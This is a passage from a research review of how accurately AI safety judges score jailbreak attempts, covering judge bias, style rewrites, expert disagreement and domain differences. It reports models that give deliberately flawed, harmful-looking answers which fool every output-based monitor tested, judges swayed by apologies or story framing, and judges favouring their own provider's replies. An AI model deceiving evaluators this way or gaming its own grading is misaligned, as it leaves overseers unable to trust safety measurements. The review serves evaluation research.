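Researchers often count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the resulting answers as harmful. This rule favours attacks that produce many answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers, if its errors are independent. The attack can then count as successful even though the target model produced nothing harmful.

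Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In the case they highlight, the repeated-sampling attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it, so comparing the uncorrected rates would have led to the wrong conclusion about which attack to defend against. As a hypothetical example, an attack with a 90% success rate and 20% precision would drop to 18%, while one with a 40% success rate and 60% precision would drop only to 24%.

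They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. At the 22% precision in their data, one flag gives a 22% chance that the target produced something harmful. If each flag were independently 22% likely to be right, five flags would raise that chance to 71% and ten would raise it to 92%. The real chances are probably lower, because answers to the same request are likely to mislead the judge in the same way.

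They also ranked the 100 requests by how accurate the judges had been on each one. Keeping only the top 41 raised average accuracy to 70%, but some of this gain comes from choosing the requests based on the same judges' results. We can learn little about the other requests from a benchmark limited to those that are easy to judge.

### Changing only the style

*A Coin Flip for Safety* changed the attack, the target and the requests together, so it is hard to tell which of them did the damage. Eiras and colleagues isolated one factor. They had a language model rewrite the 100 answers in their test set as bullet points, as a news report and as a story, and asked people to label the new versions without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for at least 99% of answers in each style, so a good judge should have given the same verdicts. The story versions caused the most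 trouble:

| Judge | Miss rate, original | Miss rate, story | False alarm rate, original | False alarm rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the four judges became more lenient and one became stricter. The news style raised the HarmBench judge's miss rate by 24 percentage points, or 12 more missed answers out of 50, while bullet points made little difference to any of the judges. The set had only 50 harmful answers, so each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points, and the smaller changes may be noise.

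Overall agreement obscured much of the increase in missed harmful answers. WildGuard's agreement fell only from 93% to 91%, while the share of harmful answers it missed rose from one in 50 to six in 50. The content was the same throughout, so the experiment did not vary the target's capability, but it suggests that a new target could mislead a judge by writing differently, without being more capable.

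*Safer or Luckier?* tested how apologetic phrasing and several other surface features affect judges that compare two answers and choose the safer one. It covered 11 judge models from five families. In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that opened with an apology but was otherwise identical, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time. Most of the other judges also tended to prefer it, but Command R preferred the original by a net 49%, and Command R Plus was nearly unaffected.

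Comparing near-identical answers exaggerates the problem, because the judge has nothing else to base its choice on. In a more realistic test, the researchers took answers from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's answers. The rate at which a judge preferred that model changed by at most 15 percentage points. The order in which the judge saw the answers had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. Even the smaller effect could reverse a close comparison if one model apologises more than the other.

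Larger judges were not reliably harder to mislead. Llama 3 70B had a stronger preference for apologies than the 8B version in the first test and a weaker one in the second. Judges that agreed more with human labels were not necessarily more robust either, so robustness has to be tested separately from agreement. The judged answers came from a mixture of models, but the researchers did not compare results for stronger and weaker models.

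### RAND's test kit

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND present a tool that anyone can use to run such checks on their own judge. The tool uses a language model to rewrite a set of responses. Some rewrites change only the layout, wording or length, so the judge's verdict should stay the same. Others reverse the correct label, so the verdict should change too. People can review the rewritten responses before the judge scores them.

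In a first trial, Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety. The judges chose between two verdicts, and their average scores were 61% to 74% on HarmBench and 63% to 79% on FORTRESS. When a rewrite reversed the correct label, they got the new label right 63% of the time on HarmBench and 50% of the time on FORTRESS. Dev and colleagues describe the judges as robust, but these results from their own tables are less reassuring.

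Rewriting explains only part of these errors. Exact copies of the HarmBench responses scored 68% on average. The trial also used only ten responses per benchmark, so a single response can change a result by ten percentage points.

In a separate test, Dev and colleagues edited 16 records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks so that each record contained a violation. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each missed two, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed five. The harmful part of such a record may be one step among many, and validating a judge on single answers does not test whether it can find that step.

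The judges in the trial made many errors even though the original responses came from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than the judges. This is some evidence that a judge can be unreliable for reasons unrelated to the ability of the model it scores.

### Same responses, different judges

Two comparisons from 2026 tested different judges on the same responses. Mu tested six judging procedures on two sets of human-labelled responses, and the results were much better than those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. On the first set, 400 responses that included refusals, the HarmBench judge agreed with the labels 88.3% of the time. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best at 92.3%.

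The first set tested the HarmBench judge on responses from models that already existed when Mazeika and colleagues trained it: Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The second set's responses came from GPT-4o mini, a slightly later model, and included no outright refusals. JADES reached 95.2% on the second set, and the HarmBench judge came third.

That second set helps explain the coin-flip result. Even the prompt that asks for a single overall verdict did well above chance on it, so removing the refusals doesn't reduce every judge to guessing. Mu's figures imply that this prompt missed 18 of the 73 successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 30 of the 257 failures, for a balanced accuracy of about 82%. Schwinn and colleagues tested different judges, apart from the HarmBench classifier. But their judges also had to score answers that another judge had already flagged, mostly wrongly,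 and this was probably a large part of the difficulty.

The high scores also warrant caution. The people who built JADES assembled the first set, and their idea of a successful jailbreak may have shaped both. That overlap is unlikely to fully explain JADES's lead, because it did just as well on the second set, which came from the developers of a rival procedure. Mu does not report results separately for each target model, so we can't tell whether GPT-4's answers were harder to judge than Vicuna's.

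Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the HarmBench judge with three small general models, each prompted to decide whether a response complied. All four read 596 responses from HarmBench's own validation set, of which people had labelled about 45% harmful. The table converts Gao's figures into error rates and adds the attack success rate that each judge would have produced:

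| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Agreement | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 3% | 16% | 90% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35% | 13% | 77% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 1% | 62% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 1% | 57% | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same responses could therefore support a claim that attacks work half the time or almost never. Gao used a single untuned prompt, so its wording may have caused some of the misses. The comparison also favours the HarmBench judge, which was tested on the kind of data it was validated on.

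Gao, like Schwinn and colleagues, recommends multiplying a judge's rate by its precision, and the table shows when this works. The HarmBench judge has a precision of 0.835, so its 53% becomes 44%, very close to the human figure. Qwen2.5-7B has a precision of 0.94, so its 8% falls slightly, even though the correct figure is 45%. Precision is measured only on the outputs a judge flags, so correcting for it cannot recover the harmful outputs the judge missed. The corrected rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety* have the same limitation and could be too low.

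Gao's study used responses from many models, but Gao too reports only combined results. Both Gao and Eiras et al. also tested deliberate manipulation, and every judge they tried was vulnerable to some form of it.

Changing a judge's prompt can matter as much as changing the model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score six target models' answers to the 400 HarmBench requests, using twelve versions of a judging prompt that all had the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Small differences in phrasing alone accounted for up to 20.1 percentage points of this range.

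Most of the variation was in requests for copyrighted text, where people could reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. In every other category, the share judged harmful varied by less than six points. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt gives the right results. Validation applies to a model and a prompt together, so a validated judge needs a new check if its prompt is reworded.

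### What happens when the target changes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the only study comparing safety judges with human labels that reports how accuracy changed with the size of the target. It found that larger targets' answers were slightly easier to judge, which is the opposite of what the mathematics experiments would suggest. At least some of the targets were more capable than their judges. For example, Qwen3 32B is a much newer and stronger model than Llama 2 13B, on which the HarmBench judge is built.

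One plausible explanation is that the labels measure only compliance, so a gap in expertise matters less. A stronger model also writes more clearly, which may make it easier to tell whether it has answered. A model with one billion parameters often produces muddled text that could be read as either an answer or an evasion.

The evidence for this is limited. It comes from only four target models in three families, which differ in style and safety training as well as ability. The StrongREJECT filter may also have let through different kinds of answers from each model. None of the four was close to the 2026 frontier, and all the judges were older or smaller than the ones a lab could use now.

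To separate the effects of capability and style, researchers would need to combine methods that these studies used separately. They could give the same requests to increasingly capable target models, rewrite all the answers in one style, as Eiras and colleagues did, and have qualified people label a sample of both the answers the judge passed and those it flagged. The shelf-life study of fine-tuned judges controlled the questions and varied the strength of the target models, but it tested mathematics. No published study appears to have done the same for harm.

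## Can a judge tell dangerous content from content that only sounds dangerous?

A judge without the expertise to check an answer has to go by how it reads, which can lead to two errors. If the score is meant to reflect real danger, the judge raises a false alarm when it flags a target model's confident response to a malware request, even though the code would never run. It misses real harm when it passes an answer that describes an industrial process in the flat tone of a manual but supplies the one detail that someone planning harm still needed. Researchers have documented the false alarms far better than the misses.

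### Hallucinated harmful answers

Mei, Liu and colleagues argued in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, meaning answers that look like a safety failure but contain nothing an attacker could use. Some contradict the request, as when a model asked for hateful text argues against hate. Others start on the request but drift to another subject, or turn into repetitive nonsense because the attack put garbled text in the prompt. A reader can notice any of these without expertise, but coherent instructions that are factually wrong are harder to recognize.

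To filter out hallucinations, Mei and colleagues built BabyBLUE, a series of checks that starts with the HarmBench classifier. Answers that the classifier flags go on to further tests, which depend on the subject. For example, BabyBLUE runs code in an isolated environment and compares chemistry answers with reference answers written by experts. Human experts then reviewed 200 answers and found 90 harmful and 110 harmless:

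| Method | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 50 of 90 (56%) | 55 of 110 (50%) |
| HarmBench classifier | 20 of 90 (22%) | 40 of 110 (36%) |
| BabyBLUE | 22 of 90 (24%) | 11 of 110 (10%) |

The extra checks removed almost three-quarters of the HarmBench classifier's false alarms but none of its misses, because they only examine answers that the classifier flags. Half of the 200 answers came from a new dataset that Mei and colleagues built around requests whose answers are hard to check, so the classifier's false alarm rate may be lower on an ordinary benchmark.

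Later work found that judges flagged answers that were much more obviously useless. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a comparison of ways to score harm, prompted judges were good at telling refusals from harmful answers but overrated answers that promised a step-by-step guide and then stopped.

Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, compared how often judges flagged genuinely harmful answers and answers written to sound harmful while being of no practical use:

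| Judge | Harmful answers flagged | Useless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96% | 91% |
| StrongREJECT | 94% | 84% |
| JailJudge | 92% | 93% |
| WildGuard | 92% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, asked about usefulness | 78% | 36% |

On a scale from 0 to 4, human annotators gave the harmful answers an average of 3.38 for usefulness and 3.65 for making sense, compared with 1.50 and 1.48 for the useless ones. An attentive reader could therefore notice that many of the useless answers were poor, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain why four judges flagged nearly all of them. More likely, those judges respond to the subject and the apparent willingness to help, whether or not the answer makes sense.

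The fifth judge shows that the question matters, though the comparison overstates how well it did. Simko and colleagues had told it to look for concrete guidance and to reject exactly this kind of useless answer. It also flagged fewer of the harmful answers, and some of the ones it didn't flag may have been real misses.

### Answers that are wrong on purpose

The wrong answers that Mei and colleagues collected were mostly accidents, caused by weak models or disruptive attacks. A capable model can also give a wrong answer deliberately. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors that make it harmless in practice. They call this strategic dishonesty. The person asking may not realise that the model has withheld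 help.

According to Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, the researchers first wanted to separate a model's willingness to fake an answer from its skill at doing so. They told each model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, and gave examples of sacrificing each. The model reasoned in a scratchpad, chose which to give up, and then answered. The requests included those from *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), a set limited to unambiguously harmful questions.

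Among more than 80 models, many frontier models preferred to give up honesty. The preference varied widely even between closely related models. Grok-3 rarely gave up honesty, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. Neither the training method, the ability to reason at length nor a general tendency to lie explained the differences. More capable models were not clearly more willing to fake answers either. Across 41 models, the correlation was 0.21, which could easily be chance.

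The researchers told models to write answers that looked harmful but were flawed, removed outright refusals, and gave the rest to eight judging methods, including HarmBench, WildGuard, JailJudge, ShieldGemma and StrongREJECT. The more capable the target model, the more often the judges counted its fake answers as successful attacks. Even StrongREJECT and HarmScore, which are designed to score usefulness as well as compliance, failed to separate fake answers from real ones with GPT-5-mini as the underlying model. Llama Guard appeared to do best, but only because it also passes a lot of harmful content.

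Panfilov and colleagues conclude that strategic dishonesty fooled every output-based monitor they tested. This is the most direct evidence that a judge's false alarms on harmful requests increase with the target's ability, as the mathematics experiments would suggest. It does not show how often models fake answers in ordinary safety tests, because these models had been told either to fake an answer or that they could.

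Part of the trend may have another explanation. A model told to write a flawed answer may include correct information anyway, and a more capable model has more correct information to include, so some of the apparent false alarms could be correct. Only an expert could rule this out for a technical request, so the researchers also needed tasks with answers that anyone could check.

### Looking inside the target model

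EvilMath and UnicornMath contain mathematics problems rewritten with harmful and harmless themes, respectively, keeping the structure of each problem the same. If a model solves the harmless version but gives a wrong number for the harmful one, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

They used these problems to test a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of its answer. They trained the probe on activations recorded while a model stated the same facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest. To score an answer, they applied the probe to each token (a word or part of a word) and averaged the results.

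According to Papernotes, the probe flagged 99.6% to 100% of fake answers to ClearHarm requests from three models with about 32 billion parameters, and only 0.5% to 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests. The gap is large, but it doesn't establish that the probe detects fake answers. The two sets of answers differ in subject as well as honesty, so a probe that detected only harmful subjects would also separate them.

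EvilMath is a fairer test because its correct and deliberately wrong answers share the same harmful theme. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of deliberately wrong answers it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was above 0.75 out of 1 for large models. The probe failed on small models, and its average score was only 0.49. That was still slightly better than GPT-5's 0.47, even though GPT-5 read the target's written reasoning, which often includes an explicit intention to deceive.

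Changing the activations gave stronger evidence that the probe had found something related to dishonesty. With the activations unchanged, about 52% of the EvilMath answers in this test were deliberately wrong. Pushing the activations in the honest direction reduced this to 5%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 96%. The probe also worked on a model that the researchers had trained to answer harmful problems wrongly without being told to.

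Earlier work reached similarly high figures on other kinds of deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025) caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated chat, but they considered this insufficient as a robust defence. Probes also require access to the target's activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models. Even a perfect probe would detect only dishonesty, so it would miss answers that are honest but wrong.

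### Checking each step against outside sources

A judge that lacks knowledge can sometimes look it up. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) introduce SEAV, a method that splits an answer into steps and searches the web for evidence on each one. It also works out which steps depend on others and checks whether their order is possible. A model then combines the results into a score for whether someone could follow the steps successfully.

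To test it, Wu and colleagues took 154 answers from the strategic dishonesty data, each from a model that had chosen to sacrifice honesty. They ran every method on the same recent judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, and compared the results with accuracy on 262 other answers that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks or failures:

| Method | Deliberately wrong answers counted as successes | Agreement with human labels on other answers |
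|---|---|---|
| Single overall verdict | 58% | 87% |
| Single verdict with web search | 57% | 86% |
| StrongREJECT | 96% | 92% |
| JADES | 79% | 81% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 82% | 84% |
| SEAV | 42% | 92% |

StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels most often, by a small margin, but it accepted nearly every deliberately wrong answer. The right-hand column alone does not show this weakness. Web search made almost no difference to the single verdict, so the benefit seems to come from checking steps separately.

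Even SEAV counted 42% of the deliberately wrong answers as successes. Some of these scores may be correct, since nobody verified that every answer was wrong. The figure also depends on the judge model, and fell to 18% when GLM-5 replaced Gemini 3 Flash.

Wu and colleagues also tested the judges without harmful material. They took 137 how-to procedures from WikiHow and reordered the steps so that at least one came before something it depended on. The reordered instructions contained the same sentences but no longer worked. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% of the procedures it had counted as successful in their original order, compared with 61% for SEAV and 72% for the single-verdict judge. However, the single-verdict judge also changed 27% of its verdicts when the new order was still valid, so part of its apparent sensitivity was inconsistency.

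The stricter standard makes a large difference on old benchmarks. SEAV rejected 26 of 51 multi-step answers that JailbreakBench had labelled successful, as well as 35% and 22% of those from two other collections, but accepted all 77 from a fourth. No expert decided whether SEAV or the original labels were right where they disagreed. SEAV can also be too lenient, because it mainly checks what an answer contains and can pass instructions too vague to follow.

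### When the human labels share the flaw

Comparing a judge with human labels helps only if the labels measure how dangerous the content is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labels responses only for compliance and counts even incomplete instructions with heavy caveats as harmful.

A deliberately wrong answer that appears to comply would therefore count as harmful, and a judge that flagged it would be marked correct. Accuracy against these labels cannot show whether a judge recognises fake answers. The study's estimate of false alarms is also conservative, because some of the flags counted as correct were presumably for answers nobody could use.

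Telling labellers to consider usefulness would not solve this for technical subjects. Papernotes reports that non-experts could not verify whether chemistry answers in the strategic dishonesty study would work. They would have to rely on confidence, detail and tone, the features that mislead the judges.

### Compliance or usefulness?

Labelling for compliance is still reasonable for some purposes. A model that tries to answer a dangerous request has failed to refuse, even if it gets the details wrong, and its next attempt or next version might get them right. Wu and colleagues say that a model should refuse some requests, such as those for child sexual abuse material or weapons of mass destruction, whether or not its answer would be accurate, and that scoring these answers on correctness would understate the risk. Compliance is also much cheaper to label.

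The argument for scoring usefulness is that harm depends on what someone can do with the answer. This matters most when comparing models of different ability. Suppose two models each comply with 20% of harmful requests, but the weaker one's answers work 10% of the time and the stronger one's work 60% of the time. The weaker model then gives usable help on 2% of harmful requests and the stronger one on 12%, a sixfold difference that a compliance score would miss.

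Strategic dishonesty makes it harder to choose between scoring compliance and scoring usefulness. A model that reliably gave attackers useless answers would look unsafe on a compliance score and safe on a usefulness score. The usefulness score seems closer to the truth, but treating faking as a safeguard would be risky. Models differ unpredictably in whether they fake answers, and Papernotes reports the researchers' concern that faking could create false confidence or spread to other subjects. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that an answer alone doesn't reveal whether its errors were deliberate. A useless answer may therefore come from a model that was trying to help and will do better next time.

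It is better to report the compliance rate and the usefulness rate separately, because the first shows how often a model's safeguards failed and the second shows what an attacker gained from those failures. Wu and colleagues propose SEAV as an addition to measures of refusal and compliance. When both rates are called "attack success rate", readers can easily mistake a compliance rate for a measure of danger.

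### Why missed technical harm is hard to count

Nearly all the evidence above concerns false alarms, partly because of how researchers chose the answers to examine. Simko et al. and Panfilov et al. tested judges on answers meant to be useless. Wu et al. re-examined answers that benchmarks had labelled successful, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only answers that a judge had flagged. None of these designs could have revealed dangerous technical content that a judge had passed as safe.

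The expert review by Mei and colleagues is an exception. In it, the HarmBench classifier missed 20 of 90 harmful answers (22%), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 32%. The counts also don't show how many of the 20 needed expertise to recognise, and the target models were from 2024 or earlier.

Finding more of the harmful answers a judge misses takes a lot of expert time because they are usually rare among the answers it passes. If one passed answer in 200 contains technical information usable for harm, an expert must read about 2,000 to find ten. At ten minutes each, that takes more than 330 hours. Finding ten false alarms is far easier. If 40% of a judge's flags are wrong, an expert needs to read only about 25 flagged answers.

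Using another model to search the passed answers reduces the cost, but that model may lack the same knowledge the first judge lacked. It may also refuse to read the material. Both Mei and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had to choose models that would not refuse to assess harmful answers, which limits the judges available.

These benchmarks are also limited by the requests they use. ClearHarm deliberately contains only plainly harmful requests, so the judge has a strong cue before it reads the answer. An expert could ask for the same information in neutral technical language, and both the request and the answer might then look like ordinary work. The small number of documented misses is therefore weak evidence that misses are rare.

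## How does judge accuracy differ between kinds of harm?

No published study appears to have compared one safety judge with experts across many kinds of harm. Existing studies each cover one or two fields, with different judges, scales and experts. Together they suggest that judges are most reliable on explicit harms such as violence, and less reliable on professional advice and technical content. The reasons seem to differ between fields. Sometimes a judge disagrees with experts who agree with each other, and sometimes the experts disagree so much that no judge could match them all.

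### Violence and regulated advice

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Six judges, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, assessed GPT-4o-mini's answers to two groups of requests. One group had 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as estimating a credit score or deciding whom to hire. The other had 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. For each answer, the judges responded to six yes-or-no questions, including whether it was safe.

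The table shows how much the judges agreed on four of the questions in English. The main figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The percentage in brackets is raw agreement.

| Question about the answer | Regulated advice | Violence and similar |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Did the target refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
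| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |

When two judges rated the safety of regulated advice, they agreed about three-quarters of the time, which is no better than chance. No people labelled the answers, so the study can't show whether the judges were right.

Some of the disagreement was about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges were far more permissive. Neither position is a factual error, and the prompt did not specify which one to apply.

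The answers about violence were also easier to judge. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers, but it almost never refused to give regulated advice. The higher agreement on violence may therefore reflect how easy refusals are to recognise more than any understanding of violence.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found it better at detecting appropriate content than at detecting omissions. For example, it passed an English answer that lacked a warning but failed the Hindi translation of that answer for lacking one.

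*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found a similar split between compliance and harm in seven areas of social harm, from human trafficking to surveillance. Two judges who scored the same 140 responses agreed almost perfectly on whether the target had complied (a kappa of 0.90) but gave the same harm score only 63% of the time. Most of the differences were a single point, and a scale leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question.

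### Chemistry and biology

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, checked a judge against specialists. It tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology and scored them in two ways, each from 0 to 100. The defence score measures how well a model holds out over a five-round conversation in which another model presses it for dangerous information. The harm score measures how useful a single answer would be for causing harm when the model complies. The main judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

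Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing which model had produced each one or how the judge had assessed it. The agreement figure in the table is an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than differences between the experts.

| | Defence | Harm |
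|---|---|---|
| A higher score means | safer | more dangerous |
| Agreement among the experts | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| Rank correlation, judge with experts | 0.777 | 0.627 |
| Experts' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores were too high on both scales, by 23.8 and 18.4 points. Because the scales run in opposite directions, it was too lenient about whether targets had resisted and too harsh about how dangerous their answers were. The harm result fits the pattern from deliberately wrong answers, where judges overestimated how usable the technical content was.

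GPT-4o-mini's harm scores were closer to the experts' for unsafe answers than for safe ones. Its scores were typically 31.7 points too high for answers that most experts considered safe, but typically differed by only 2.3 points for answers they considered unsafe. This is reassuring about missed harm, but a judge that gave every answer a fairly high score would show the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini did better than that, since it ranked the answers similarly to the experts. However, with only 50 answers, the true rank correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.79.

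The defence scores are more worrying because the judge was most lenient where targets had given away the most. Its typical error was 3.5 points on conversations that the experts considered safe and 46 points on those they considered unsafe. The defence score reflects both whether the target gave in and how much dangerous information leaked, and a judge may need to know the subject to recognise how much leaked.

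Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. The average harm scores of all 12 models fell within 8.6 points of each other, so an error that varies by several points between models could change even their order. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other judges did on average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for answers from other companies' models.

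### Medicine

A medical answer can be unsafe because it is more confident than the available information supports. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would acknowledge the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question. Four models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) replied to each conversation, and the same four then judged all 200 replies.

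Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the replies without seeing the judges' verdicts or which model wrote each one. The stricter clinician passed 52% of them and the other passed 70%, while the judges passed between 66% and 84%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both. Even among the 31 replies that all four judges passed, the stricter clinician failed eight.

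The independent clinicians agreed with each other on only 37 of the 50 replies (a kappa of 0.47), so some of these differences could be matters of opinion. Afrasyab's counts do give a minimum number of errors on the replies where the clinicians agreed. Both clinicians failed 13 replies, of which GPT-5.5 passed at least seven, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at least six each, and Grok 4.3 at least three. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise miss rate, but disagreement between the clinicians cannot explain these errors.

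Flawed test items do not seem to explain them either. Some messages that had been cut in half still contained an answerable question, or an administrative task where uncertainty didn't matter. Afrasyab classified 28 of the labelled replies as responses to clinical questions that really were missing relevant information. On those replies, the gap between the judges' average pass rate and the three-person majority's pass rate widened from 21 to 29 percentage points.

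Judges also tended to favour the model from their own provider, which in this study was always the judge itself. GPT-5.5 counted 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the other three judges counted 30% of them on average. Using their verdicts instead of its own moved GPT-5.5 from second place to third. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model, which explains part of the gap. After adjusting for general leniency, Afrasyab still found an own-provider effect across the four judges (p = 0.04). The estimated effect for GPT-5.5 was about ten percentage points, but too uncertain to rule out zero.

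### Mental health

Two 2026 studies of mental health found very different levels of agreement among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four models on eight five-point scales, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the response stated the limits of an AI system. Although the psychiatrists had first practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, the intraclass correlations were only 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. Responses about suicide and self-harm produced some of the largest disagreements.

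Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist consistently applied a different standard. The first prioritized whether a response could hurt someone. The second worried that a safe but cold response would drive people away from help. The third prioritized cultural context, and gave a high mark for stating limits only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI. Of the 170 responses that the first psychiatrist gave a 4 for stating limits, the third gave 163 a 2.

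Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, got much better agreement on an equally sensitive subject. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with varying levels of suicide risk, and three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation. The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians. Four judge models using the same form scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the clinicians' consensus. The judges still missed 15% to 23% of the cases that the consensus placed in the most harmful category.

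The specific form probably helped the clinicians agree, but the studies also differed in other ways. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and between batches they received feedback on how well they agreed. A shared employer and repeated feedback could make people's standards more similar even with a vaguer form.

Bentley and colleagues also give some evidence on newer targets. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha against the consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o's conversations, although that difference was within the margin of error. During practice, ratings had been less consistent for chatbots that gave longer, broader answers. Newer models' answers may therefore be harder for both people and judges to score. Each comparison rests on only 30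 conversations.

High raw agreement can be misleading here too. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge matched two human experts on 78% to 87% of verdicts about 100 counselling dialogues, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

### Finance and cybersecurity

Judges can do well on financial harm when the question is whether the target helped with wrongdoing. For *FinSafetyBench* (2026), three annotators with graduate training in finance labelled 100 examples per jailbreak method for whether the request sought help with wrongdoing and whether the reply gave it. The judge, Qwen3-32B, matched the majority label 93.6% of the time, with a miss rate of 8.5% and a false alarm rate of 4.2%. The judge had flagged about half the sample, so these rates would differ in an ordinary test.

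This result is compatible with the poor agreement on regulated advice. Helping someone commit fraud and giving an ordinary customer a prediction without caveats are both financial harms. A judge can usually identify the first from the request and the target's willingness to help, but identifying the second depends on what standard of care the adviser should meet. Finance specialists sometimes disagree on such questions at first. In *FinGuard* (2026), three experts checking for breaches of financial rules initially agreed on 86.9% of labels.

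No public study appears to compare a safety judge with experts on harmful cybersecurity output. FUSE includes a small cybersecurity trial with three target models and 16 scenarios, but its expert check covers only chemistry and biology. Running code can show whether some attacks work, but it can't replace an expert's assessment of an attack plan or of how much the answer adds to what an attacker already has.

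Studies of defensive security work offer a rough guide to judge accuracy. *SecRespond* (2026) tested AI agents on responding to security breaches. One expert graded ten attempts at each of 60 checkpoints, and the expert's scores correlated at 0.96 with the average of three judges' scores. The expert and the judges used the same rubric, and the study could not measure how much experts disagree because it had only one. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model chose the better of two answers to security questions. It agreed with human experts 80% of the time unaided and more than 90% with reference documents that experts had selected.

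### The ceiling set by expert disagreement

A judge cannot agree fully with experts who disagree with each other. In the medical study, the two independent clinicians gave different verdicts on 13 of 50 replies. On each of those, any judge had to contradict one of them. A judge that was right on every undisputed reply would therefore agree with the two clinicians 87% of the time on average:

(37 + 13/2) / 50 = 0.87

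The actual averages were 77% for Grok 4.3 and 71% for each of the other three judges. These judges fell 10 to 16 points short of 87%, which is the fair comparison.

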